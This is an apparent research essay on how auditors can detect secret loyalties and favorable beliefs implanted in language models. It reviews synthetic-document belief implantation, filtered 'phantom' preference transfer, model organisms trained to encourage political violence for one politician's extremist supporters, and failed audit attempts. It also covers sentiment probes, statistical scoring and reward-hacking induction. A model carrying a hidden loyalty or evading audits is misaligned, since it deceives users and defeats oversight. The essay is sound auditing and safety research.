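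Training favors a disposition to serve the firm over favorable beliefs about it only if it includes examples where praising the firm and helping it call for different responses, as in the previous section's monopoly case. Without such examples, the training puts no particular pressure on the model to track the firm's interests. I expect most crude attempts at favoritism to lack them, since people who want a model to favor a firm tend to think of favor as praise.

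### Texts that describe the entity as good

A developer can change what a model believes through synthetic document fine-tuning, which means having another model write many news articles, textbook passages and similar documents that take a claim for granted, then training the first model on them as if they were ordinary text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built on a method from Wang and colleagues (2025) and tested how deep these beliefs go, mostly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

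The researchers trained models on false claims, one of which was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Without mentioning the claim, they asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Models trained this way generally applied the claim in their answers. Belief fell only slightly when the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In four-turn debates with a second model, the trained models often argued back.

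Models gave up a claim much more easily when it appeared only in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen such beliefs by training models to absorb whatever facts a prompt lists. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs still did not withstand repeated push-back.

Slocum and colleagues had less success with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* suggests that we should expect such cases because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher can check.

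Probes gave a similar picture. A probe that had learned to separate ordinary true statements from false ones classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to pick out implanted falsehoods. These succeeded with most claims and failed on the most plausible ones, all of which concerned recent events. (A probe can also pick up on some oddity of the synthetic documents, so success doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claim.)

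"This firm's software is reliable" is a plausible claim, so training on texts that take it for granted should install a favorable belief that also affects practical tasks. It is uncertain whether the model would also come to believe that the firm is "good" or "trustworthy". Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual beliefs and note that they did not cover normative ones. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* offers some indirect evidence from political attitudes. After training on liberal or conservative conversations, models shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected a task about gender bias.

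The depth of these beliefs complicates the news-of-harm test in the previous section. An admirer with a deeply trained belief might reject the report of forged certificates and keep recommending the software, so the test could not distinguish it from a promoter.

A model trained on flattering articles about a firm may develop a habit of mentioning the firm as well as a good opinion of it. Slocum and colleagues had to take precautions because their models otherwise brought up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions.

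Training on documents about the model itself can have different effects from training on documents about the firm. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, used texts that discussed a tendency of Claude, Anthropic's model, to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. Training on these texts could make the behavior more or less common, even though they contained no demonstrations of it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Similarly, texts that portray an assistant as devoted to a firm might install a disposition to serve the firm rather than a high opinion of it. An auditor with access to the training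 documents should check whether they describe the firm or the assistant.

### Examples of praise

Training a model on praise for a firm, written in the model's own voice, almost certainly installs a habit of praising the firm, at least in answer to questions like those in the training data. It may also raise the model's opinion of the firm, because a good opinion is a simple explanation for many kind remarks. I expect it to install little disposition to serve the firm, since nothing in the examples depends on what the firm stands to gain.

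Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied a related kind of training in which the examples contain no visible praise. They told a "teacher" model to write short answers while feeling warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, then filtered out every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers were ones like "59°" in reply to a request to convert a temperature. Other models trained on these answers began to name the target when asked for their favorite country, religion or president. In one set of runs, GPT-4.1 chose the United Kingdom half the time and Reagan 80 percent of the time. Models trained on answers from a teacher without the warm instructions almost never chose the target.

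The effect persisted even when a different model rewrote every answer, though it fell to 44 percent for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn during pretraining to associate patterns of wording with particular entities, so that a faint pattern in the answers can point to the target. They have not identified the pattern.

The new preference was broader than a single memorized name. After training on the Catholicism data, models also named related branches of Christianity, and counting these answers usually raised the score. In a test with 30 public figures, the training tended to work better for figures the model already found admirable, although this trend was noisy in the largest model. Both results fit a change in attitude somewhat better than they fit a fixed response.

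But a model could name a favorite country without admiring it. A better-informed filter later removed answers from the United Kingdom data that included "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a party checklist with "Bin liners" on it. These are things a British person might say, though they don't praise Britain. A model that had learned to sound British could name the United Kingdom as its favorite country because a British person would. The effect remained after the answers this filter caught were removed, so if British mannerisms explain it, fainter traces of them must be enough.

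Draganov and colleagues also made another set of training answers by steering the teacher toward the target sentiment without filtering the results, so the answers expressed the sentiment openly. In most settings, fewer than 20 percent of the trained models' answers named the target or something close to it. Draganov and colleagues find this confusing, and steering may have damaged the text in some other way. Still, the result is a good reason not to estimate a model's opinion from the amount of praise in its training data.

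None of these experiments asked a model to do anything for Britain, so they can't show a disposition to serve it. The way the models failed audits is slight evidence against such a disposition. When Draganov and colleagues asked models trained to favor Reagan direct questions, such as what their favorite thing was, a judge found something odd in 100 percent of the evaluations, compared with 30 percent for a model without that training. A model trying to help Reagan discreetly would have had some reason to name something else.

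### Examples of acting for the entity

Examples of help are more likely to install a disposition to serve, but only if the help takes different forms and depends on what the entity needs. If every example shows the same kind of help to the same kind of user, the model can fit the examples by learning only a habit. Lamerton and Roger's model organisms are closer to this case.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage political violence, sabotage and similar acts when a user with extreme views wanted to help a particular politician. The models were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants with everyone else, so the training data also contained refusals, some to users who supported the politician but showed no signs of extremism and some to extremists who supported somebody else. They also trained a fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, without the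 refusals.

Lamerton and Roger checked that the training had worked by testing the models on new conversations. These were written by a different model from those that wrote the training data, and they included user traits and writing styles that were not in the training. A Claude model judged whether each reply encouraged the user. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and in the other five it labeled the reply as encouraging when the human did not. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model encouraged the user.

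| Model | Extremist supporter of the politician | Supporter without the trigger | Extremist supporter of another politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32B | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7B without refusals | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors five levels of knowledge. At level 1, auditors knew only that a model can have a hidden objective. At level 2, they knew that it can have a secret loyalty. Level 3 added the condition that triggers the loyalty, level 4 replaced that condition with the politician's name, and level 5 gave them everything. At each level, the auditors tried five fixed techniques, such as asking the model outright or writing the start of a confession for it to complete, with 30 attempts per technique.

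Up to level 3, none of these attempts exposed the loyalty in any model, even when the auditor knew the trigger. At level 4, when the auditor knew whom to ask about, direct questions exposed it in 10 to 17 percent of attempts on the three main models, and no other technique did better than 13 percent.

At level 5, Lamerton and Roger also read conversations produced by Petri, a tool in which one language model interrogates another. They saw the loyal behavior in 40, 50 and 40 percent of conversations with the 1.5B, 7B and 32B models, with 20 conversations per model. But the 1.5B model without loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent. Apparently, a small model with weak refusals will encourage an extremist if pressed hard enough, and when the extremist supports the politician, this looks like loyalty to the politician.

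The remedy is to change the politician and keep everything else the same. In Petri's tests of the trained 7B model, conversations about the original politician scored higher than those about four other politicians on three of the four relevant scales. The fixed techniques gave a similar result, with 18 percent for the original politician and 4 to 8 percent for the others. These comparisons establish that the behavior is specific to the original politician, but not that it serves that politician.

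I think the models mostly show a trained habit, although one with a complicated trigger. A supporter who commits sabotage in a politician's name will often do the politician great harm, so a model that cared about the politician's interests and served them competently would talk many of these users out of it. The training data, as Lamerton and Roger describe it, never required the model to distinguish crimes that would help the politician from disastrous ones. The model could learn to encourage extremists who support this politician without estimating the politician's interests.

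The model trained without refusals points the same way. Its mistakes were concentrated on politicians who resembled the original one politically, which Lamerton and Roger interpret as loyalty to a category. A disposition to serve one politician might extend to allies, but it should not extend to people merely because they are similar. A learned response easily could. (The 19 percent in the table is probably too high, since the judge overcounted in these cases. Lamerton and Roger put the likely figure nearer 13.)

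The behavior also weakened in conversations unlike those in training. Three further models, trained on the loyal examples diluted with ordinary conversations, encouraged the extremist in 55 to 65 percent of the test conversations but in only 3 of 300 conversations with Petri. Similarly, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes how training a model directly on the situations in a safety test can suppress misbehavior there without necessarily making the model behave well elsewhere.

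The loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations to install, while a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase made the model declare its love for the politician, reached 100 percent in under 1,000. This difference need not mean that the model learned something more sophisticated than a habit, because a habit that depends on the user's views, the politician's identity and the course of a long conversation should also take longer to learn than a catchphrase. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behavior. They did not measure the models' opinion of the politician, so a favorable belief may exist alongside the habit.

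Examples like these are easier to spot in training data than the ones in *Phantom Transfer*. Lamerton and Roger asked a small Claude model to rate random training conversations for how concerning they were. When one in eight conversations came from the loyal set, so did five of the seven that got the top rating. By contrast, the filters that Draganov and colleagues tested caught less than 6 percent of the answers in their data, even when given a full description of the attack.

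### Whether training selects a character

Some experiments suggest that fine-tuning can install much more than the training data contains, although the three kinds of data discussed so far seemed to install roughly what they contain. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on harmless-looking biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog, without including his name. The model linked the details to Hitler and began answering as him. The researchers could also confine the effect to prompts that asked for a particular format. In another case, training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

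Marks and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call the persona selection model. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and they predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character. People who use old names for birds tend to come from an earlier era. Similarly, a programmer who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably not a decent person, which would explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes express a wish to harm humans.

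On this view, a model trained to speak warmly of a firm could take on the character of a person who speaks that way, including the person's other traits. Many such people both like the firm and work for it. If training selects one of them, the model could acquire favorable beliefs about the firm and a disposition to serve it together, from data that showed only the favorable beliefs.

Yet not everyone who praises a firm is its employee. A satisfied customer likes the firm and has no interest in its profits, while a salesman may promote products he considers mediocre. Suppose, to simplify, that training weighs these two characters by how well each explains the examples. Then

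P(salesman | data) / P(customer | data) = [P(salesman) / P(customer)] × Π [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, salesman) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, customer)].

If the salesman and the customer are equally likely to give a compliment, a thousand compliments multiply the odds by 1 and leave them where pretraining put them. If the salesman is four times as likely as the customer to keep quiet about the payroll problem, three examples of that silence multiply the odds in the salesman's favor by 64. Fine-tuning need not follow this rule exactly, and Marks and colleagues do not state it, but they describe training as giving more weight to some hypotheses about the Assistant and less to others. On that account, the result depends on whether the examples include things a mere admirer wouldn't do, and a few such examples may be enough.

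Whether users asked for the praise should also matter. Marks and colleagues point out that a model trained on insecure code does not become broadly malicious if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, because writing it is then following instructions. By analogy, a thousand advertisements written at a user's request should give the model little evidence about the Assistant's attitude to the firm, and less than a thousand unrequested plugs in answers to other questions.

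Kwon, who wrote a post on backdoors and secret loyalties, thinks the Hitler result is as far from strategic loyalty as a mere preference for Britain is. He accepts that a capable model already knows what the Chinese Communist Party is and what it wants, but he thinks that making the model pursue those aims is the hard part, and that training it on examples of favorable advice in a chat might not lead it to act for the party while writing military software. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that anyone who inserts a loyalty has to get one specific goal into the model and be confident that it worked, which is a version of the alignment problem that developers have not solved.

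A commenter on Kwon's post replied that the task is much easier than he assumes. A model told in a prompt that it is secretly loyal to the party can already predict how such a person would behave, because its pretraining data are full of advertisers, influencers and propagandists who push an agenda while trying to seem impartial. Training would only have to select a familiar character, so the commenter expected a fairly small amount of data to suffice. The argument is strongest when the principal is the model's own developer, because loyalty to one's creators is common among people and fictional characters, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes.

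I find the commenter persuasive about ability but less so about what training installs. A model that can play a loyal agent when told to has the necessary knowledge, but it also knows how to play a disloyal one. The Hitler result shows that a few facts can elicit an entire personality, though that personality belongs to a heavily documented individual with aims of his own. To support the commenter's position, someone would have to train a model only on warmth toward an organization and then find it making sacrifices for that organization, such as steering a user toward a worse product or keeping silent when praise would do damage. Neither *Phantom Transfer* nor *Weird Generalization* reports such a test. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their model explains what AI assistants do.

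The evidence for Kwon's side has an equally large gap. Draganov and colleagues measured which entities their models favored but did not test whether the models served them, so their results cannot show that the models were warm toward an entity without being disposed to serve it. Lamerton and Roger's experiment used 60,000 conversations, but that figure is weak evidence of how much data a general loyalty would need, because their training taught the models to refuse in nearby cases and to help in only one way. It may have needed so much data because it was so narrow. Kwon calls the size of the difference an open empirical question. The commenter suspects that neither kind of training needs much data, but also thinks the best way to find out is to run the experiment.

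## Searching for a favorable belief with sentiment and attribute probes

An auditor can look for a favorable belief more directly with a probe than by asking a model about its favorite country or president. LoyalLens's probe distinguished a loyal model from a neutral one, but a probe can also measure how favorably a single model represents an entity.

### Building the direction

The auditor first chooses an attribute more specific than "good", which combines qualities that an entity can have separately. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, borrowed two scales from the psychology of first impressions, warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can carry out their intentions). For a software firm, competence and trustworthiness are probably the most useful attributes, because texts about reliable software might raise perceived competence without changing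 perceived trustworthiness.

The next step is to collect sentences that show the attribute and sentences that show its opposite, run them through the model and average the activations of each group:

d = mean(positive) − mean(negative).

Anything equally common in both groups cancels out of *d*, so the sentences should come in pairs that differ only in the attribute. For example, "Northgate's auditors found the accounts in order" is paired with "Northgate's auditors found the accounts in disorder", so every firm appears in both groups.

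The positive and negative sentences also have to match in tone. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave each of 221 neutral events a good and a bad outcome, and had GPT-4o write every version in four tones and for four audiences. In three models, one shared direction closely fitted the average difference between good and bad, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98 on new events. But in a typical single pair, it accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference, and part of the remainder depended systematically on tone and audience. If an auditor's positive sentences read like press releases and the negative ones like customer complaints, *d* will partly measure formality.

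The auditor also has to choose which layer to probe. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that one open model encodes positive and negative emotion in its early layers, while another develops the distinction gradually through its late layers. The auditor should use held-out sentences to choose the layer before looking at the suspect's score.

### Checking the direction on new entities

A probe trained on sentences about Northgate can do well on new sentences about Northgate just by detecting the name. The test set should therefore contain entities that the training set does not.

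Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, ran into this problem with eight news outlets. They showed vision-language models the same articles under different mastheads and asked whether the source was credible. A simple probe perfectly separated the four reputable outlets from the four disreputable ones at every layer, including the first, where the model has barely processed the input. But when Liao and Cao gave the outlets random labels, probes still learned these with 64 percent average accuracy. So they switched to predicting the model's credibility score for an outlet held out from training. That probe worked best at layer 19 of 28, where it explained 79 percent of the variance in those scores.

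A probe can also score well by picking up on individual words. Deas and McKeown compared their probes with classifiers that only counted words. The classifiers did nearly 20 points better on warmth than on competence, so vocabulary alone can raise a warmth probe's accuracy more than a competence probe's. Sentences with misleading vocabulary make a harder test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used such a test on probes for the capabilities a user's request calls for. With misleading wording, the probes' accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94 to 60 percent, while the accuracy of classifiers that saw only the text fell from about 85 percent to between 36 and 39. To test a trustworthiness probe, the auditor could use praise that contains negative words, such as "No investigator has ever caught Northgate in a fraud".

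The probe is also worth testing on a different industry. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a probe for dubious research methods transferred from one subject area to another with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92 in two models, while a probe for impossible statistics stayed near chance, at 0.52 and 0.56. An auditor whose probe does not transfer should choose another attribute, because its scores on the suspect firm would be meaningless.

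### Scoring the suspect

The auditor now puts the suspect's name into neutral sentences, such as "The fourth name on the list is Northgate", and reads the activations *h* at the end of the name. The score is

c = (h − mean(negative))·d / (d·d),

which is 0 for the average negative sentence and 1 for the average positive one. Averaging over several dozen neutral sentences reduces the noise. The auditor does the same for the matched controls and repeats everything on the model from before the fine-tuning.

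Fine-tuning can rotate the direction a probe measures. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied truth probes to models before and after training that made them broadly malicious. In the largest model, the probe directions from before and after training had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. The researchers therefore fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model and put all scores on a common scale from false to true, much like *c*. Probes from the original models gave equal or larger shifts, which is reassuring. An auditor can use both the original and refitted probes and distrust a result that appears with only one.

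Often the developer has not released an earlier model to compare with. If the model belongs to an open family, the published base model (the version before any training as an assistant) can be used instead. But the comparison then includes the effects of all the ordinary later training, which changes preferences among companies by itself. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found that models tend to say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In three open models, most of this change came from direct preference optimization, a stage that trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. It raised the probability of the recommended brands by 11 to 24 points, although the 260,000 answer pairs for one of the models almost never named those brands.

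Parikh measured answers, not activations, but a small specialist firm's score on a competence probe might well rise for the same reason, even if no one had tampered with the model. The controls should therefore be other small specialist firms. The base model may also make less use of such representations. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, induced positive or negative activation patterns in models and found that these influenced later choices, but had almost no effect in a base model.

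An auditor who lacks even a base model can compare the suspect model with other developers' models. If three unrelated models all rate the firm slightly above its rivals and the suspect model rates it far above them, shared reputation does not explain the gap, though innocent differences between developers might. Parikh found that Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 percent of their answers about AI assistants, while other developers' models recommended it in 15 percent. Google's models, however, recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other developers' models did.

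### A worked example

Suppose the auditor has the earlier model and 200 controls. Scores are in units of the standard deviation of the controls' scores in the earlier model. The accounting firm scores 0.3 before fine-tuning, slightly above the average control, and 1.9 afterwards.

The second score alone is unremarkable. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 3 percent of firms lie above 1.9, which is six of the 200 controls. The change is more informative. The firm moved by 1.6, while the controls moved by 0.1 on average, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.4. Its shift is therefore

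(1.6 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 3.75

spreads above the controls' average. If the firm were just another control, a shift at least this large would have a probability of about 0.00009.

That probability is correct only if the auditor suspected this firm from the start. If the auditor instead scanned 200 entities and picked the one that had risen most, a large shift is more likely to have occurred by chance. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the probability by the number of comparisons.

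| What the auditor did | Comparisons | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tested one firm named in advance | 1 | 0.00009 |
| Scanned 200 entities | 200 | 0.018 |
| Scanned 200 entities on three attributes | 600 | 0.053 |

The result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold for the scan of 200, but not for the scan on three attributes. The correction is too strict for the three-attribute scan, because scores for competence and trustworthiness tend to rise together. A shift of 3 spreads would not be significant even in the scan of 200, since nearly one such scan in four would contain a shift that large by chance.

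The correction also assumes that the shifts follow a normal distribution far into the tail, where 200 controls provide little evidence. If the shifts had the same spread but heavier tails, like Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, more than a third of scans would turn up an entity at 3.75 spreads or beyond. Ranking the entities avoids this assumption, but the probability of coming first out of 201 is about 0.005, which becomes about 1 when multiplied by 200.

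Repeating the measurement with new neutral sentences would show whether the firm's score really changed, but not why. To investigate the cause, the auditor could fine-tune several copies of the earlier model on harmless data and see how large the biggest change in any entity's score typically is.

### What probes have found so far

Sentiment is easy to read from a model's activations. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a usable sentiment direction from as few as 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, using GPT-2 and Pythia models that were small even then. Five ways of computing the direction gave similar results, and the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from a trained classifier. The direction also reflected context. In a sentence such as "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt"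 registered as negative in the first layer and positive by the tenth.

The models also used the sentiment direction. Ablating it in one Pythia model cut accuracy from 100 to 62 percent on movie reviews the model had classified correctly before the ablation. Guessing would give 50 percent. Ablating random directions changed almost nothing.

Work in 2025 and 2026 went beyond positive and negative wording. Deas and McKeown had models write messages in the style of particular users, such as a friendly and meticulous one, then probed what impression those messages made. The probes recovered warmth with 80 to 90 percent accuracy and competence with 75 to 85 percent. When a user asked "What is your impression of me?", the models nearly always chose the flattering option, so their accuracy was close to chance. This is a good reason to look for an opinion with a probe rather than a question, although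 an impression of a user from one message differs from a settled view of a company.

Trustworthiness has been harder to find. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) probed three models on 1,400 personal accounts of purchases, which readers had rated for trustworthiness, and reached accuracies of 62 to 67 percent. These figures may overstate how well the probes work, because each is the best result from many attention heads, the small components that move information between words. Two of the models have about a thousand heads. With 280 test accounts and evenly split labels, the best of a thousand probes guessing at random would be right about 60 percent of the time. Readers also rated whether an account seemed sincere, not whether the company in it deserved trust.

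Liao and Cao studied credibility judgments, which are closer to what an auditor is looking for because they attach to named organizations. Changing only the outlet's name moved the model's log-odds of calling the source credible from 6.3 for the *New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ordering of outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a reviewer of news sources, but with only eight outlets the 95 percent interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

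Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* whether a model represents things as good for its own purposes or only stores facts about them. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks, computed a utility for each task from the choices, and fitted a probe to predict it. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 and 0.94. A probe on a separate text encoder, which represents only what the task says, did worse.

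They then told one of the models to play an evil character. The probe had scored harmful tasks 4.52 below harmless ones, but now scored them 1.15 above, while the text-encoder probe still scored them lower. The direction therefore seems to follow what the model currently favors. An auditor hopes to find this sort of representation for a firm, but Gilg and colleagues found it for tasks.

### How a probe can mislead

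A high score may just reflect a good reputation. A model trained on thousands of admiring articles about Toyota will probably score Toyota highly, and Toyota may deserve it. Comparing the firm's shift with those of its controls removes most of this problem. Real news can still cause a shift, so if the firm won a major award between the two versions' training cutoffs, the auditor should look for controls that won one too.

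The activations at an entity's name can carry sentiment from the surrounding sentence. Tigges and colleagues found that models store the sentiment of a phrase on words with none of their own, such as commas and names. In stories about people who love or hate parties, altering the activations at two commas affected the answer about as much as altering the phrases before them. A probe applied to "Northgate" in "The scandal engulfed Northgate" may therefore be measuring the sentiment of "scandal". Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so only the words before the name can affect its activations, and the auditor should keep those words neutral and identical for every entity.

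The sentence must also be equally true of every firm. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, derived an axis from a model's agreement or disagreement with statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". It correlated at 0.96 with an axis for pleasant and unpleasant words, and at 0.995 with one for true and false statements about alphabetical order. A probe for "good" may therefore partly measure whether the model agrees with what it is reading. If so, "Northgate sells accounting software" would favor Northgate over a shoe company, because the same statement about the shoe company would be false. A sentence giving the firm's place in an arbitrary list avoids this problem.

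A subtler mistake is to confuse the model's own assessment with its representation of what other people think. Models do represent other people's beliefs. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used individual attention heads to decode the beliefs of a character in a scene. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the credibility people assume a source has and the credibility that third parties report. A model might represent the trade press as admiring the firm and still represent the firm's software as poor.

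Varying quality and reputation independently in the contrast sentences helps separate them. Some sentences describe software that works and others describe software that fails, and in each group reviewers admire half the products and despise the other half. Averaging over the reviewers' opinions gives a direction for quality, and averaging over quality gives a direction for reputation. If fine-tuning has moved the firm's representation only along the reputation direction, the model has learned that people praise the firm.

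Fine-tuning on praise can also teach a model to voice an opinion without changing much else. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of several historical figures. The trained model identified itself as the right character 98 percent of the time, but false statements that the character would have believed moved only 0.05 of the way from false to true on the truth probe. In the malicious model, false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities moved by 0.28. Learning to praise the firm might likewise barely change a model's score on a competence probe. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, and training on praise makes praise of the firm more likely.

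Finally, the probe may find a property that the model never uses. In Liao and Cao's experiment, the reputable and disreputable outlets were separable from the first layer on, but transplanting activations from one outlet to another had almost no effect on the credibility judgment until layer 19. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for attributing a belief to a model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe can give some evidence for all of these except use.

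### The subject of the training

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave a mark that looks like an attitude to that subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 models whose training was known. An AI agent given the activation differences and five queries identified the broad subject in 91 percent of cases, while an agent given 50 queries but no activation differences did so in 39 percent. One of the models had learned to love cats from training on lists of numbers. Translating its activation differences into words put "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the top results.

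Those words name the subject, and a model trained on veterinary manuals might produce them too. The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training text concerns the same thing, a model can reduce its loss by representing that thing all the time, even when processing unrelated text. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their training texts and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text. A thousand articles praising the accounting firm could leave a trace that names it, and so could a thousand attacking it, because both sets are about the firm. The name doesn't show whether the model regards the firm favorably, serves it or only predicts that text will mention it.

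If the articles are all favorable, the trace may also contain a favorable tone. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to the activations for any text. Every entity's score then changes by the same amount, δ·d/(d·d), so subtracting the controls' average shift removes the effect. An auditor who measured only the firm would see its score rise and might conclude that the model had come to admire it. Real traces are less uniform than this and generally stronger near the start of a text, which is a reason to put the firm's name later in the sentence.

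Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the trace. The researchers added it to 40,000 documents about false facts. One tenth as much ordinary text weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the broad subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama. Somebody who hides a loyalty in a commercial model will probably train it alongside a lot of other material, so an auditor can't count on finding such a trace, and failing to find one doesn't show that the model has no hidden loyalty.

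### What a positive or negative result implies

If the firm's score on a validated probe has risen well above those of its controls, the model probably represents the firm more favorably than it did before. That makes a favorable belief more likely, but it is only weak evidence against a disposition to serve, since a model can have both. The result also does not show whether the representation affects any recommendation.

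A negative result rules out only changes in opinion large enough for the probe to detect. With the controls in the worked example, the firm's score would have to move by about 0.8 standard deviations to stand out if the auditor had named the firm in advance, and by about 1.5 if the auditor had scanned 200 entities. The auditor can check the probe's sensitivity by training a copy of the earlier model on documents that praise one of the control firms, then seeing whether the probe finds the belief. Repeating the measurement under several prompts also makes sense, because Gilg and colleagues' results suggest that a favorable view can depend on the character the model is playing, and a narrow loyalty may stay dormant without its trigger.

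If a probe that passes these checks finds no shift, the model probably hasn't acquired a much higher opinion of the firm. If the model still began recommending the firm after fine-tuning, it more likely has a disposition to serve the firm or a trained habit of recommending it, and a sentiment probe cannot distinguish between the two.

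## Checking whether a favorable view changes what the model does

A probe may show that a model thinks more highly of the accounting firm than of its rivals, but that alone doesn't establish how the opinion affects the model's advice and work, if at all. Ordinary commercial models have measurable preferences among countries, charities and AI companies, although nobody is known to have trained them to be secretly loyal to any of these. In experiments published in 2026, such preferences had large effects on some tasks and none on others.

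### Writing for a cause the model prefers

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether a model writes better when good work will bring about something it prefers. The study covers seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They began by measuring each model's preferences, making it choose between two outcomes thousands of times, with every pair in both orders. Three sets of outcomes concerned lives saved: people of a given religion, animals of a given species, and people from a given country. A fourth set contained policies, such as a carbon cap or a wider use of the death penalty. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices, which treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve. In its general form,

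P(i chosen over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where *u* is an outcome's average value, σ is the spread around that average, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The further apart two averages are, the more predictable the choice.

To test the fitted rankings, Zhou and Ackerman held out 5 percent of the pairs. The rankings predicted the models' choices on those pairs with 94.4 percent accuracy on average, and the lowest accuracy for any model and set of outcomes was 88.9 percent. Models also almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer. Some of the rankings are probably not what any developer intended. For example, GLM-5.1 ranked saving one artificial intelligence last on the animal list, just below saving one cockroach.

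The models then entered writing competitions with short essays, grant proposal abstracts, incident postmortems (reports on technical failures) and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Two versions of each prompt differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. There were 75 pairs of entries for each combination of model, task and outcome set, or 8,400 in all. A panel of three other models compared the entries in each pair without seeing the sponsor's promise, and could declare a tie.

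Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95 percent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. The task averages ranged from 47.9 percent for translations to 53.8 percent for grant abstracts, and all four intervals included 50.

The panel tied on more than half of the pairs and picked a winner in the other 3,865. So even at the top of the interval, offering a preferred outcome would have produced only about three more wins than losses per hundred pairs.

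### Why the null result is informative

We would expect a win rate near 50 percent if the models' preferences gave them no incentive to write better. But we would expect the same if the judges could not recognize better writing, or if the models were already writing as well as they could or had ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons to address these possibilities.

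| Entry whose wins are counted | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Preferred outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |
| Appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

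The appeal for effort stressed the importance of the competition and of performing well. It clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to do better and the judges could tell when they did. The texts also differed in length, which doesn't depend on the judges. The appeal lengthened the average postmortem by about 66 words, while a preferred outcome lengthened it by fewer than two.

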